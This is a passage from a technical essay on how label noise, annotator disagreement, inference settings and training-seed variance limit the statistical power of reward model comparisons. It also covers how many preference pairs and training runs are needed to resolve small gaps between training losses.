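Only discordant pairs affect a comparison, so the label error rate among those pairs is the one that matters. It may well be higher than the overall rate, because pairs that are close in quality are hard for both annotators and reward models. If 10% of all labels are wrong but 25% of those on discordant pairs are, the test set has to be 4 times as large as it would with no wrong labels, rather than the 1.6 times that the overall rate would suggest.

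Label errors are worse when they favour one of the models. Suppose that on 10% of pairs the annotators chose the longer response although the shorter one was better. Model A, which tends to favour longer responses, agrees with these labels 60% of the time and model B 40%. The models are equally accurate on all other pairs. The benchmark then shows A ahead by 2 points, although B would be ahead by 2 with correct labels. With a $d$ of 15%, A's false lead would be significant 80% of the time on a test set of 2,900 pairs, and almost certainly significant on one of 29,000.

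Reward models differ in their bias towards longer responses, and noisy training data seems to increase it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, after swapping a random share of the labels. Swapping 10% lowered pairwise accuracy by only 0.9 points, a difference that would take about 14,500 pairs to detect reliably at a $d$ of 15%. But the correlation between reward and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped. A test set biased towards length would therefore offset some of the accuracy that a model loses to worse training data.

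### Disagreement and mistakes

The size of $e$ depends partly on what counts as an error. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale without a tie option. Their agreement, measured by a weighted Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.489 on the raw data. The researchers then kept the three most similar annotations per pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% of pairs with an average preference near zero brought it to 0.878. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports 0.890 for a newer set of 40,476 pairs. Since the rise from 0.489 to 0.878 came entirely from discarding data, the higher figure is a poor guide to how often a new annotator would agree with the label.

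Most of the disagreement between annotators has causes other than carelessness. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual annotations in two datasets and found substantive disagreement about the better response on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. It then identified the causes in samples of these pairs, allowing several per pair. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, and an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%. Factual errors or broken output in a response played a part in only 14% and 24%.

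Differences in taste affect statistical power in the same way as mistakes. If 70% of people prefer one response, a single vote goes against the majority 30% of the time even if nobody makes a mistake, and the formula applies with $e$ = 30%. Clearer instructions can reduce mistakes, but where tastes differ, only more votes will reveal the majority, which may not be the same in every group. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the labels that crowdworkers and domain experts gave in MultiPref. On the 2,885 pairs where each group was unanimous, the groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. This is a lower bound because it leaves out the harder pairs. Across the whole dataset, the two experts on a pair gave different answers 50.1% of the time.

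The choice of labeling group can also affect a comparison of models. Jha tested three language models as judges, and all agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. Gemma-4-26B led Qwen3.6-27B by half a point on the experts' labels but trailed it by one point on the crowd's. These gaps are too small to show which judge is better, especially as Jha computed the scores on somewhat different items. But each judge's score shifted by more than many of the gaps that reward model papers report.

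People also give inconsistent answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. Agreement was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If participants had stable preferences and each answer had the same independent chance of contradicting them, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is too small to take this figure literally, and some participants may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the possibility that some annotators have no preference and answer only because the task requires it. Collecting more votes on such a pair would not recover a correct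 label, because there isn't one.

### What audits have found

Estimates of the label error rate in one dataset can differ by a factor of two. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, audited the 8,552 test pairs of HH-RLHF. They matched each pair they checked with a similar pair whose label seemed to contradict it, and used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge which label was wrong. It judged 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs to be mislabelled. At that rate, the whole test set has the statistical power of about 3,400 correctly labelled pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) describes flipping 25% of the dataset's labels because a reward model disagreed with them, and policies trained on the flipped labels improved more than those trained on the originals. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates the error rate at 39%.

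These three rates would multiply the number of pairs needed by 2.5, 4 and about 20. The highest rate, 39%, is hard to believe if the errors are random. A perfect model scores $1-e$ on a test set with wrong labels, so no model could score above 61%. Yet the models that Song and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF scored 68 to 69% on the uncorrected test pairs. Either the true rate is lower, or many of the "errors" follow a pattern that models can learn, in which case the simple formula, which assumes random errors, does not apply.

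The audit's own labels are noisy too. Among 450 suspicious test pairs and their matches, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. Song and colleagues also had two other language models check the pairs. All three models agreed on only 48% of them and unanimously confirmed 38 errors. Correcting the 191 errors Gemini confirmed raised the scores of four models trained on differently cleaned data by 0.7 to 0.9 points. The gap between the best and worst of the four grew from 0.51 to 0.59 points, as the formula predicts, but the increase amounts to only about seven pairs.

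Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, audited reward model benchmarks with a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. They applied it to 114 models, six of them reward models, and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. For each item they fitted one curve in which the probability that a model agrees with the label approaches 1 as its ability increases, and another in which that probability approaches 0. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. The language model GPT-5.4 reviewed the arguments on both sides and judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or a matter of taste, compared with 3% of the others.

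A flag is only a reason to check an item. GPT-5.4 may make the same mistakes as the strong models whose disagreement triggered the flag. The method also flagged six items from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which expert validators had agreed. Strong models probably chose the same plausible wrong answer to each.

### Preference labels and correctness labels

Most of the benchmarks in the audit replace people's preferences with some test of correctness. The table lists how the builders obtained their labels and what share of items Land and Bikel flagged, after removing ties and items that all the language models answered alike. RM-Bench tests reward models on pairs that differ subtly in content or style.

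| Test set | Source of the labels | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | Existing human preferences, filtered by hand | 13% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | Unit tests for code, graded solution steps for mathematics | under 1% |
| RewardBench 2, Factuality | Agreement between two language models | 10% |
| RewardBench 2, Precise Instruction Following | A program that tests the constraint, plus a manual check | 21% |
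| RewardBench 2, Math | Majority vote, plus a manual check of every item | 9% |
| RewardBench 2, Safety | Rubrics applied by GPT-4o, plus manual checks | 7% |
| RewardBench 2, Focus | Rejected responses written to an altered prompt, no check of single items | 10% |
| JudgeBench, Knowledge | Exam answer key, checked by a program and a language model | 14% |
| RM-Bench, hard chat pairs | Errors inserted into a good response, plus a human check | 32% |

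An automatic check does not guarantee a good label. In the hard chat pairs of RM-Bench, the chosen response is deliberately brief and the rejected one detailed, so the chosen response's lack of detail can outweigh the error inserted in the rejected one. In Precise Instruction Following, a response can satisfy the constraint and still serve the user worse, although Malik and colleagues checked each item for this. Some of the 21% may be correct labels that strong models get wrong, since a program notices a forbidden letter more reliably than a language model does.

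Land and Bikel also found a model that benefits from wrong labels. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2, agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. About 10% of RewardBench 2's items are flagged. If the overall pattern holds there, the 40 points of extra agreement would add about 4 points to the model's score, and it led the runner-up by 2. Land and Bikel could not tell whether test items had leaked into the model's training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to public benchmarks.

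Where correctness labels are reliable, they give much more power per item. A pair with a 2% chance of a wrong label provides as much power as nearly six pairs with a 30% chance, because 0.96² is 5.8 times 0.4². In PPE's human preference set, each of the 16,038 pairs has one vote, and Frick and colleagues rely on the size of the set to average out individual noise. A larger set reduces the scatter, but it cannot restore the part of the gap between models that the noise removed. If 30% of votes go against the majority, the set has the power of about 2,570 correctly labelled pairs. At a $d$ of 25%, its minimum detectable effect is 1.1 points, or 2.8 points when measured as agreement with the majority. One of PPE's correctness benchmarks has 2,560 pairs and would have about the same power if those pairs did not come in groups of five per question.

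Collecting three votes per pair and taking the majority lowers a 30% error rate to about 22%, which doubles the power per pair but triples the number of votes. If prompts and responses are cheap and annotators are expensive, single votes on three times as many pairs give more power for the same money.

Correctness labels capture only part of what people prefer. Frick and colleagues assume that an expert would always prefer the correct answer, which is reasonable for mathematics but doesn't help to rank two correct answers that differ in length or tone. A group that wants to know whether a new loss captures users' tastes better has to use the noisy preference labels.

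### When the same model gets different scores

A user of RewardBench's software reported that one reward model, beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, scored 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0% on the same data with batch sizes of 1, 2 and 3. The batch size is the number of texts the model processes at once, and nothing else had changed between the runs. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, a post in Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes the search for the cause.

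The test set had 985 prompts, so the largest difference was about 50 pairs. Rounding errors alone could hardly explain it, because they should flip results in both directions. Even if a fifth of all pairs had flipped at random, the typical net change would have been about 14 pairs.

Texts in a batch must be the same length, so the software pads short ones with filler tokens and may cut long ones. The post found that the software had cut off one model's end-of-text token, which supplies the reward. The user had also applied the wrong chat template, the formatting that separates the user's turn from the model's. Batching was broken in another architecture, DeBERTa, where five identical copies of a text in one batch received scores from −2.74 to −1.98. After the developers turned off the cutting and moved the padding to the left, the beaver model's scores varied by 1.4 points across five batch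 sizes. With the correct template, they varied by 0.9 points across four.

Numerical precision probably accounts for much of what remained. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions slightly affects the result, and the batch size can change that order. The effect on a model's score depends on how many pairs have margins near zero between the chosen and rejected responses, which the average margin does not show. Interconnects suggests that models with larger margins should be more stable, but in its own reruns a model with an average margin of 2.6 moved by 1.1 points and one with an average margin of 0.8 moved by 1.0.

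The post concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most results, but newer evidence is more encouraging. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers, which, like reward models, score text without generating any. At full 32-bit precision, changing the batch size flipped none of 226,104 predictions. In bf16, a 16-bit format, it moved one predicted probability by 56.7 percentage points, although labels changed mainly where the margin was small. Padding had a larger effect, but only in models that number token positions from the start of the padded text. Left-padding changed no labels in Qwen3, which encodes relative positions.

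Random flips from rounding act like a little extra sampling noise. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) compared batch sizes of 1 and 8 in bf16 and found a net change of at most 3 answers in 225. That is 1.3 points, enough to decide a close comparison on a small subset, but the effect shrinks as the test set grows. A cut-off token or a wrong template shifts the score in one direction and can affect one architecture but not another, so adding pairs or using a paired test won't remove the shift. Running both models at full precision with a fixed batch size takes little compute, and scoring a few hundred pairs again at batch size 1 would expose most of these faults.

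Language models used as judges are far less stable. The three judges in Jha's experiments reversed their preference on 24 to 45% of items when Jha swapped the order of the two responses. When Jha kept the prompt and seed the same but asked one judge for a bare digit instead of a structured answer, it gave the same verdict as before on only 47.2% of 500 items.

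## What happens when the same reward model is trained again

A one-point gap between single runs of two recipes is weaker evidence that one recipe is better when scores vary more between runs of the same recipe.

### Twenty-five copies of one reward model

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this spread by repeating the whole training process, including pretraining. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. The pretraining seed determined the initial weights and the sample of web text. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task.

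In two of the tasks the models learned from preference pairs: summaries of Reddit posts, and replies from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In the third they judged whether a single summary agreed with its source. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across the 25 models, in percentage points:

| T5 size | Summaries | Helpfulness | Agreement with source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million parameters | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
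| 770 million | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

On the two preference tasks, the spread is 0.3 to 0.8 points, with no consistent trend by model size. This is small compared with most of the gaps between model sizes in the same experiment, but not compared with the gaps that decide many comparisons. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, two runs of the same recipe differ by more than a point 31% of the time.

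These figures combine the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Most developers download a pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, so they would see part of the spread. Eisenstein and colleagues give one standard deviation for all 25 models, which does not show how large that part is. It should be no larger than the full spread, so 0.3 to 0.8 points is a rough upper limit for someone who repeats the fine-tuning of these particular models.

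The reward models differed more than their accuracies suggest, since two models can have similar accuracy without being right on the same pairs. When two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, on both preference tasks and at all three sizes. Two models choosing at random would differ 94% of the time. The responses that each model scored highest also got lower scores from models with a different pretraining seed than from models with the same seed.

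These results all come from T5, which predates the chat models that developers now turn into reward models. The largest version used had 3 billion parameters. The evidence from newer base models comes from far fewer runs.

### Repeats on newer models

Malik and colleagues describe the best results in their tables as the top scores "across hyperparameters and seeds", so they trained at least some recipes more than once. Their list of hyperparameters includes two pairs of models that appear to be repeats, since the models in each pair have the same base model, training data, learning rate and number of epochs. One pair scored 60.0 and 59.1 on RewardBench 2, and the other scored 72.9 and 71.9.

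These gaps of 0.9 and 1.0 points are about twice the half-point gap between the stages of Tulu 3 in the same study. If the rows are true repeats, they imply a seed standard deviation of about 0.7 points, similar to T5's. But two pairs give only a rough idea of the noise, and the 95% interval around that 0.7 runs from 0.35 to 4.2 points. The models in a pair may also differ in some setting that the list leaves out.

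Other kinds of fine-tuning can be much less stable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a 36-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek, using the same configuration with three seeds. The runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The low run scored 35.6 on logic, against 56.2 and 54.0 for the others, and it left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3%. A reward model outputs a single number, so it cannot lose points over answer format, and its spread is probably smaller. Still, two nearly identical scores and one much lower score are a reason for caution about formulas that assume a normal distribution.

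### Where the randomness enters

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, came close to isolating the effect of the reward head's initial weights. They partly trained one reward model based on Google's Gemma-2B-IT, attached nine more heads, froze everything else, and trained all ten heads together on the same data. On four parts of RewardBench, the variance of the ten rewards for a single response averaged more than 4.

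The margin between the chosen and the rejected response also varied widely from head to head. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the heads had learned different preferences, but the variation alone doesn't show this. If one head's scores were double another's, their margins would differ on every pair, yet both would rank every pair the same way. The heads also trained for only half an epoch, so some of their disagreement is probably left over from their random starting weights. Fitting a linear head to frozen features with the Bradley–Terry loss is a convex problem, which normally has a single best solution, so longer training should bring the heads closer together.

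The clearest separation of the effects of initial weights and data order comes from a different task, language model pretraining. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) trained five 300-million-parameter models per condition on 200 million tokens. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

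Varying either source alone produced nearly all of the spread seen when both varied. If the two sources added up, varying both would have produced a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to say which source matters more, since the 95% interval for the standard deviation of 0.0082 extends from 0.005 to 0.024.

The likely explanation is that training amplifies small differences. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, replicated an earlier finding that changing a single bit in the starting weights causes as much variation between runs as changing the whole seed, although the result depended on the length of training. Jordan also reviews earlier experiments with conflicting results. One found that fixing the data order made no difference, and another found that data order mattered more than the initial weights.

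Reusing the same seed may not reproduce a run, because rounding can differ slightly between two runs on the same hardware and training can amplify the difference. Kim and colleagues ran most of their jobs on software that reproduces results bit for bit, but many training setups do not guarantee this.

None of these experiments trained the model on a fresh sample of data. If a group collected another 50,000 preference pairs from the same annotators, it would get a different model. The seed standard deviation measures only how much results vary when a group repeats a recipe on the same data, so it understates how much they would vary between groups that each collect their own.

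### Better models and lucky models

When ten training runs of the same recipe get different scores, some of the models may be better than others. Or the models may be equally good but make mistakes on different items, so that their scores depend on which items the test set happens to include. A larger test set reduces the differences due to the choice of items, but not those due to model quality.

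To separate real differences between runs from luck on the test images, Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on the CIFAR-10 dataset at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4. When Jordan split the test images in half, the top quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so almost all of their advantage was luck.

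This luck can be calculated. Suppose a share $\varepsilon_i$ of all runs get item $i$ wrong, and that a mistake on one item makes a mistake on another no more likely. The variance of the test score between runs is then

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

For the 64-epoch runs, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. The remaining variance corresponds to real differences in quality of only about 0.03 points.

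For reward models there is a convenient shortcut. The probability that exactly one of two runs gets item $i$ right is $2\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Averaged over the test set, this is the discordance rate between two runs of the same recipe, written here as $d_s$. So the seed variance on a test set of $n$ pairs is approximately

$$\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 \approx \sigma_q^2 + \frac{d_s}{2n}$$

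where $\sigma_q$ is the standard deviation of the runs' true accuracies, the ones they would show on an unlimited number of pairs. Suppose several runs of a recipe have a standard deviation of 0.71 points on 2,000 pairs, and any two of them disagree on 10% of the pairs. The second term is then 0.10/4,000, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Subtracting the variances leaves another 0.5 points for $\sigma_q$. On 50,000 pairs the luck would shrink to 0.1 points, but the real differences would still be 0.5. (With only a few runs, the subtraction can come out negative, in which case the data cannot separate the two.)

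The gaps of 0.9 and 1.0 points between repeated rows in RewardBench 2 could be due to chance alone. The benchmark's weighting makes it about as precise as one with 1,290 equally weighted items. If two equally good runs disagree on 10% of items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.88 points, which is close to both gaps.

Seed noise in reward models may not all be of this harmless kind, because Jordan found several exceptions. After only 4 epochs, the image classifiers had a standard deviation of 0.56 points where the formula predicted 0.22, so real differences made up about 85% of the variance. Real differences were also large when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, and when fine-tuning was unstable. Fine-tuning was unstable for BERT-large, an early language model, but not for the smaller BERT-base.

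Developers usually train reward models for one or two epochs and test them on benchmarks whose prompts differ from the training data, which resembles two of the exceptions. But they start from a pretrained model, as in the BERT-base case. Settling the question requires measurement, but the item-by-item results of a few runs are enough.

### Counting the same noise once

The paired standard error for two checkpoints, $\sqrt{d/n}$, already includes some seed noise. When one run of recipe A and one run of recipe B disagree on a pair, the cause may be a lasting difference between the recipes or chance mistakes in those two runs. Adding the full seed variance to $d/n$ therefore counts those chance mistakes twice.

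To avoid this, take the part that would appear between two runs of the same recipe out of the discordance rate. With $k$ runs of each recipe, and assuming both recipes have the same seed noise, the variance of the difference between their average scores is

$$\text{Var} \approx \frac{d-d_s}{n} + \frac{2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k}$$

Take the earlier comparison of 2,000 pairs, where A led B by 2 points and the two disagreed on 15% of pairs. Suppose $d_s$ is 10% and $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is 0.71 points, as above. With one run of each recipe, the standard error is

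$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15-0.10}{2{,}000} + 2\times 0.0071^2} \approx 1.12 \text{ points}$$

Using $d/n$ alone gives 0.87 points, which is too small because it leaves out real differences in quality between runs. Adding the whole seed variance to $d/n$ gives 1.32, which is too large. The correct figure changes the conclusion, because A's lead has a p-value of about 7% as a comparison of the two recipes, up from 2% as a comparison of the two checkpoints.

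### How many seeds a comparison needs

If the test set is fixed, only the second term of the variance matters. Setting the true difference $\Delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors, as for the minimum detectable effect, gives the number of seeds for each recipe:

$$k \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{\Delta^2}$$

At a seed standard deviation of 0.7 points, detecting a one-point difference takes about 8 seeds per recipe, or 16 training runs in all. A half-point difference takes about 31 seeds per recipe. These counts assume that the standard deviation is known. If it has to be estimated from the same runs, a t-test needs about one more seed per recipe.

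Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, uses the same formula and calls the result a variance budget. Verma trained language models with reinforcement learning, and the results had a standard deviation of about 5 points across seeds. At that spread, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 seeds per arm, 3 points takes 44 and 2 points takes about 100. The standard deviation is seven times that of the T5 reward models, and the required number of seeds grows with its square, so detecting the same difference takes about 50 times as many seeds as it does for those reward models. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, with a standard deviation of 4.4, calculated that they would need 11 seeds per arm to confirm their largest effect at 90% power and about 40 to confirm one half that size, but they lacked the resources for either.

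Verma warns against putting the wrong standard deviation into the formula. A claim about the number of seeds requires the standard deviation between independent runs, not the variation between successive checkpoints of one run or the sampling error of the test set.

Verma also recommends lowering the variance instead of adding runs. In one comparison, a version of the model with 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation of the 16-bit version, which reduced the required number of seeds from 56 to about 7. But with only four seeds in each condition, estimates of spread are noisy, and a ninefold difference in variance could be due to chance.

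### One budget for pairs and seeds

The seed formula only covers comparisons on a fixed test set. Eight seeds per recipe can show that A beats B by a point on 2,000 particular preference pairs, but not that A would win on another 2,000 pairs from the same source, because a recipe can have a lasting advantage on the items that happened to be in the test set. The noise from the choice of items is the first term of the variance, $(d-d_s)/n$, and retraining doesn't reduce it.

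The table gives the minimum detectable effect in percentage points with both terms included. As in the example, it assumes a $d$ of 15%, a $d_s$ of 10%, and a $\sigma_q$ of 0.5 points.

| Preference pairs | 1 run per recipe | 3 runs | 8 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.2 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 50,000 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

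For example, with 2,000 pairs and three runs per recipe, the variance is 0.05/2,000 + 2 × 0.0071²/3 ≈ 0.000058. The standard error is therefore 0.76 points, and multiplying it by 2.8 gives the entry of 2.1. Each of the other rows needs its own $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, which falls as the test set grows.

Suppose a group has 2,000 pairs and one run per recipe, and can detect a difference of 3.1 points. Using five times as many pairs would lower that to 2.3, but with one run per recipe, no number of pairs could lower it below 2.0. Keeping the original pairs and doing three runs per recipe would lower it to 2.1, and more runs could lower it further, but not below 1.4. To detect a difference of one point, the group needs about 10,000 pairs and 8 runs per recipe.

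The best mix of seeds and labelled pairs depends on what each costs. When a training run takes an hour and people have to label the pairs, adding seeds costs less. When one run occupies a cluster for days and thousands of labelled pairs are already available, it makes sense to use all the pairs before adding seeds. The best mix also depends on $\sigma_q$. If it were 0.1 points instead of 0.5, a single run per recipe on 10,000 pairs would be enough to detect a difference of 1.2 points.

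The entries for three runs are somewhat optimistic, because they treat the seed variance as known.

### Resampling pairs and runs together

A bootstrap can take both sources of noise into account without separate estimates of $d_s$ and $\sigma_q$. It needs a table for each recipe with one row per run, one column per preference pair, and a 1 or 0 in each cell:

1. Draw $k$ runs of recipe A with replacement from its $k$ runs, and do the same for B.
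2. Draw $n$ preference pairs with replacement, and use this same draw for every run of both recipes. If several pairs share a prompt, draw prompts instead and keep their pairs together.
3. Average the accuracy of the drawn runs on the drawn pairs for each recipe, and record the difference.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the differences.

When there are few runs, the bootstrap underestimates one source of variance and overestimates another. With three runs, it reproduces on average only two thirds of the variance between runs, because some draws contain the same run two or three times. It also counts the variance from the chance mistakes of particular runs on particular pairs about 2.3 times, because those mistakes enter through both the draw of runs and the draw of pairs.

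In the example with 2,000 pairs, overcounting is the larger error, and the bootstrap standard error is about 0.87 points instead of 0.76. With 50,000 pairs there is little to overcount, and the standard error is too small, at 0.37 points instead of 0.43. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, the comparison of reward model losses described earlier, resampled prompts and three runs, so its intervals could be too wide or too narrow. The variance formula avoids both errors on average, and counting how often runs of the same recipe disagree takes only a few lines of code.

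### When shared seeds help

Researchers often train both recipes with the same seeds and compare them seed by seed, for the same reason they test two models on the same pairs. If a data order or set of initial weights raises both recipes' scores, the shared gain cancels in the difference. If the scores of runs that share a seed have correlation $\rho$, the seed variance of the difference falls from $2\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/k$ to $2(1-\rho)\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2/k$. A correlation of 0.5 would halve the number of seeds needed.

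The correlation is probably much lower than that. As a rough guide, in pretraining runs by Kim and colleagues, fixing the data order removed about 14% of the variance in loss and fixing the initial weights removed about 23%, which corresponds to correlations of 0.14 and 0.23 between runs of a single recipe. Runs of two recipes with different losses should be even less correlated, because their weights diverge from the first update. A shared seed is meaningless when the recipes use different training data or base models of different sizes, because the same seed then produces unrelated random choices.

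Pairing by seed also raises the threshold for significance. With three seeds per recipe, an unpaired t-test requires a gap of 2.78 standard errors, while a paired t-test, which has only three differences, requires 4.30. The paired test is the better choice only if the two recipes' results have a correlation of at least about 0.6 across seeds. Sharing seeds does no harm in itself, as long as the analyst does not assume an unmeasured benefit.

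Changing the pretraining seed changed which responses the T5 reward models preferred, so a comparison of two losses should train both reward models from the same base model. The result then holds for that base model. A group that wants a more general answer can repeat the comparison on several base models.

### Why three seeds are not enough to measure the spread

Three runs are a common choice and much better than one, but they give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. For a normal distribution, the 95% interval extends from 0.52 to 6.3 times the estimate. Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points from three runs and report an interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. The interval narrows to 0.60 to 2.9 times the estimate with five runs, 0.69 to 1.8 with ten, and 0.78 to 1.4 with 25.

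The uncertainty carries over to any plan based on the estimate. Suppose three pilot runs of a reward model have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. By the formula, detecting a one-point difference then takes 8 seeds per recipe, but the true requirement could be as low as 3 or as high as 300. If the standard deviation is in fact 0.7, a t-test with three seeds per recipe would detect a true one-point difference only a little more than a quarter of the time.

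Pooling makes the estimate of spread more precise without extra runs. A group that compares five recipes with three seeds each can average the five variances, provided the recipes are about equally stable. The interval then narrows to between 0.70 and 1.75 times the estimate, about as good as eleven runs of one recipe. But occasional collapses like the one in the Greek experiment are easy to miss. If one run in ten collapses, all three seeds will look normal 73% of the time, and the estimated spread will then be far too small.

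## Experiments that compare training losses

The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the direction of each preference. Most proposed replacements either add information, such as how strongly annotators preferred a response, or change how much each pair contributes to training. Papers typically report that a new loss improves accuracy by one or two points, but two runs of the same training recipe can differ by about that much.

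### The losses and their motives

In these formulas, $m$ is the strength of a preference, $y$ is an annotator's rating of a single response, and $h$ is the vector from which the reward head computes the reward. The other symbols are as before.

| Loss | Formula | Motive |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$ | Make the labels as probable as possible |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m)$ | Demand a wider gap in reward where annotators saw a bigger difference |
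| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$ | Count strong preferences more heavily than slight ones |
| Regression | $(r-y)^2$ | Predict the rating of each response on its own |
| Classification | $-\log\sigma(r_c)-\log(1-\sigma(r_r))$ | Sort responses into good and bad without comparing them |
| NormBT | $-\dfrac{\mu}{\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert}\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)$ | Stop pairs of very different responses from dominating training |
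| BSR | $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r)+\lambda\left(\sum_{\text{batch}} r\right)^2$ | Keep rewards centred on zero, so that few become extreme |

Meta introduced the margin loss in *Llama 2* (2023). Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer2-Preference, moved the preference strength outside the logarithm to make the scaled loss. Suppose annotators called the chosen response much better ($m=3$) and the model already scores it one point higher than the rejected one. The plain loss is 0.31, the scaled loss 0.94 and the margin loss 2.13. The margin loss keeps widening the gap in reward until it is well past three, and Wang and colleagues worry that this could undo correct predictions. The scaled loss reserves its largest penalties for pairs that the model ranks incorrectly.

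NormBT comes from Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*. They worked out how far one pair moves the weights of the reward head under the plain loss:

$$\text{size of update} = \bigl(1-\sigma(r_c-r_r)\bigr)\times\lVert h_c-h_r\rVert$$

The first factor measures how wrong the model is, which should drive learning. The second measures the distance between the model's representations of the two responses. Two programs that differ by one character have nearly the same $h$, so the pair barely changes the model's parameters even when the model ranks it wrongly. NormBT weights each pair by the running average distance $\mu$ divided by the pair's own distance, which keeps the typical weight near one. For the rest of the network, the relation is only an upper bound and depends on a smoothness assumption, so Xie and colleagues tested it empirically. The distance had a correlation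 of 0.93 with the full gradient term in Gemma-2B. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the correlation was 0.68 at first and 0.93 after some training.

BSR stands for batch-wise sum-to-zero regularization. Hong, Lee and colleagues proposed it in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025).

### How large a gap has to be

Most of these experiments used RewardBench, on which large reward models score above 90%. Two such models disagree on fewer than the 15% of pairs assumed in earlier examples. If the discordance rate in each section of the benchmark is close to $p(1-p)$, the standard error of the difference between two models near 93% is about 0.55 points. A gap between two checkpoints is then significant if it is at least about 1.1 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 1.5 points.

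Comparing losses also requires an estimate of the seed standard deviation, which hardly any of these papers measured. Three near-repeats allow a rough estimate. Wang and colleagues retrained one of their best models after removing 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, and its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, removed about 3,000 of their 80,000 training pairs for the same reason, and their two models rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and from 93.8 to 94.3. Liu, Zeng and colleagues were surprised that removing contaminated data raised the scores, and suggest that the removed pairs expressed preferences at odds with RewardBench's. Retraining alone could also explain the increases. If the removed data made no difference, the three changes imply a seed standard deviation of 0.36 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 1.3.

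A gap of less than 1.1 points between single runs is therefore unresolved, however stable the training is. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.7 points, as in some of the T5 reward models, a gap must reach about 2 points to be resolved. Whether a gap between 1.1 and 2 points is resolved depends on a noise level that nobody measured, so such gaps count as unresolved here.

### Does the strength of a preference help?

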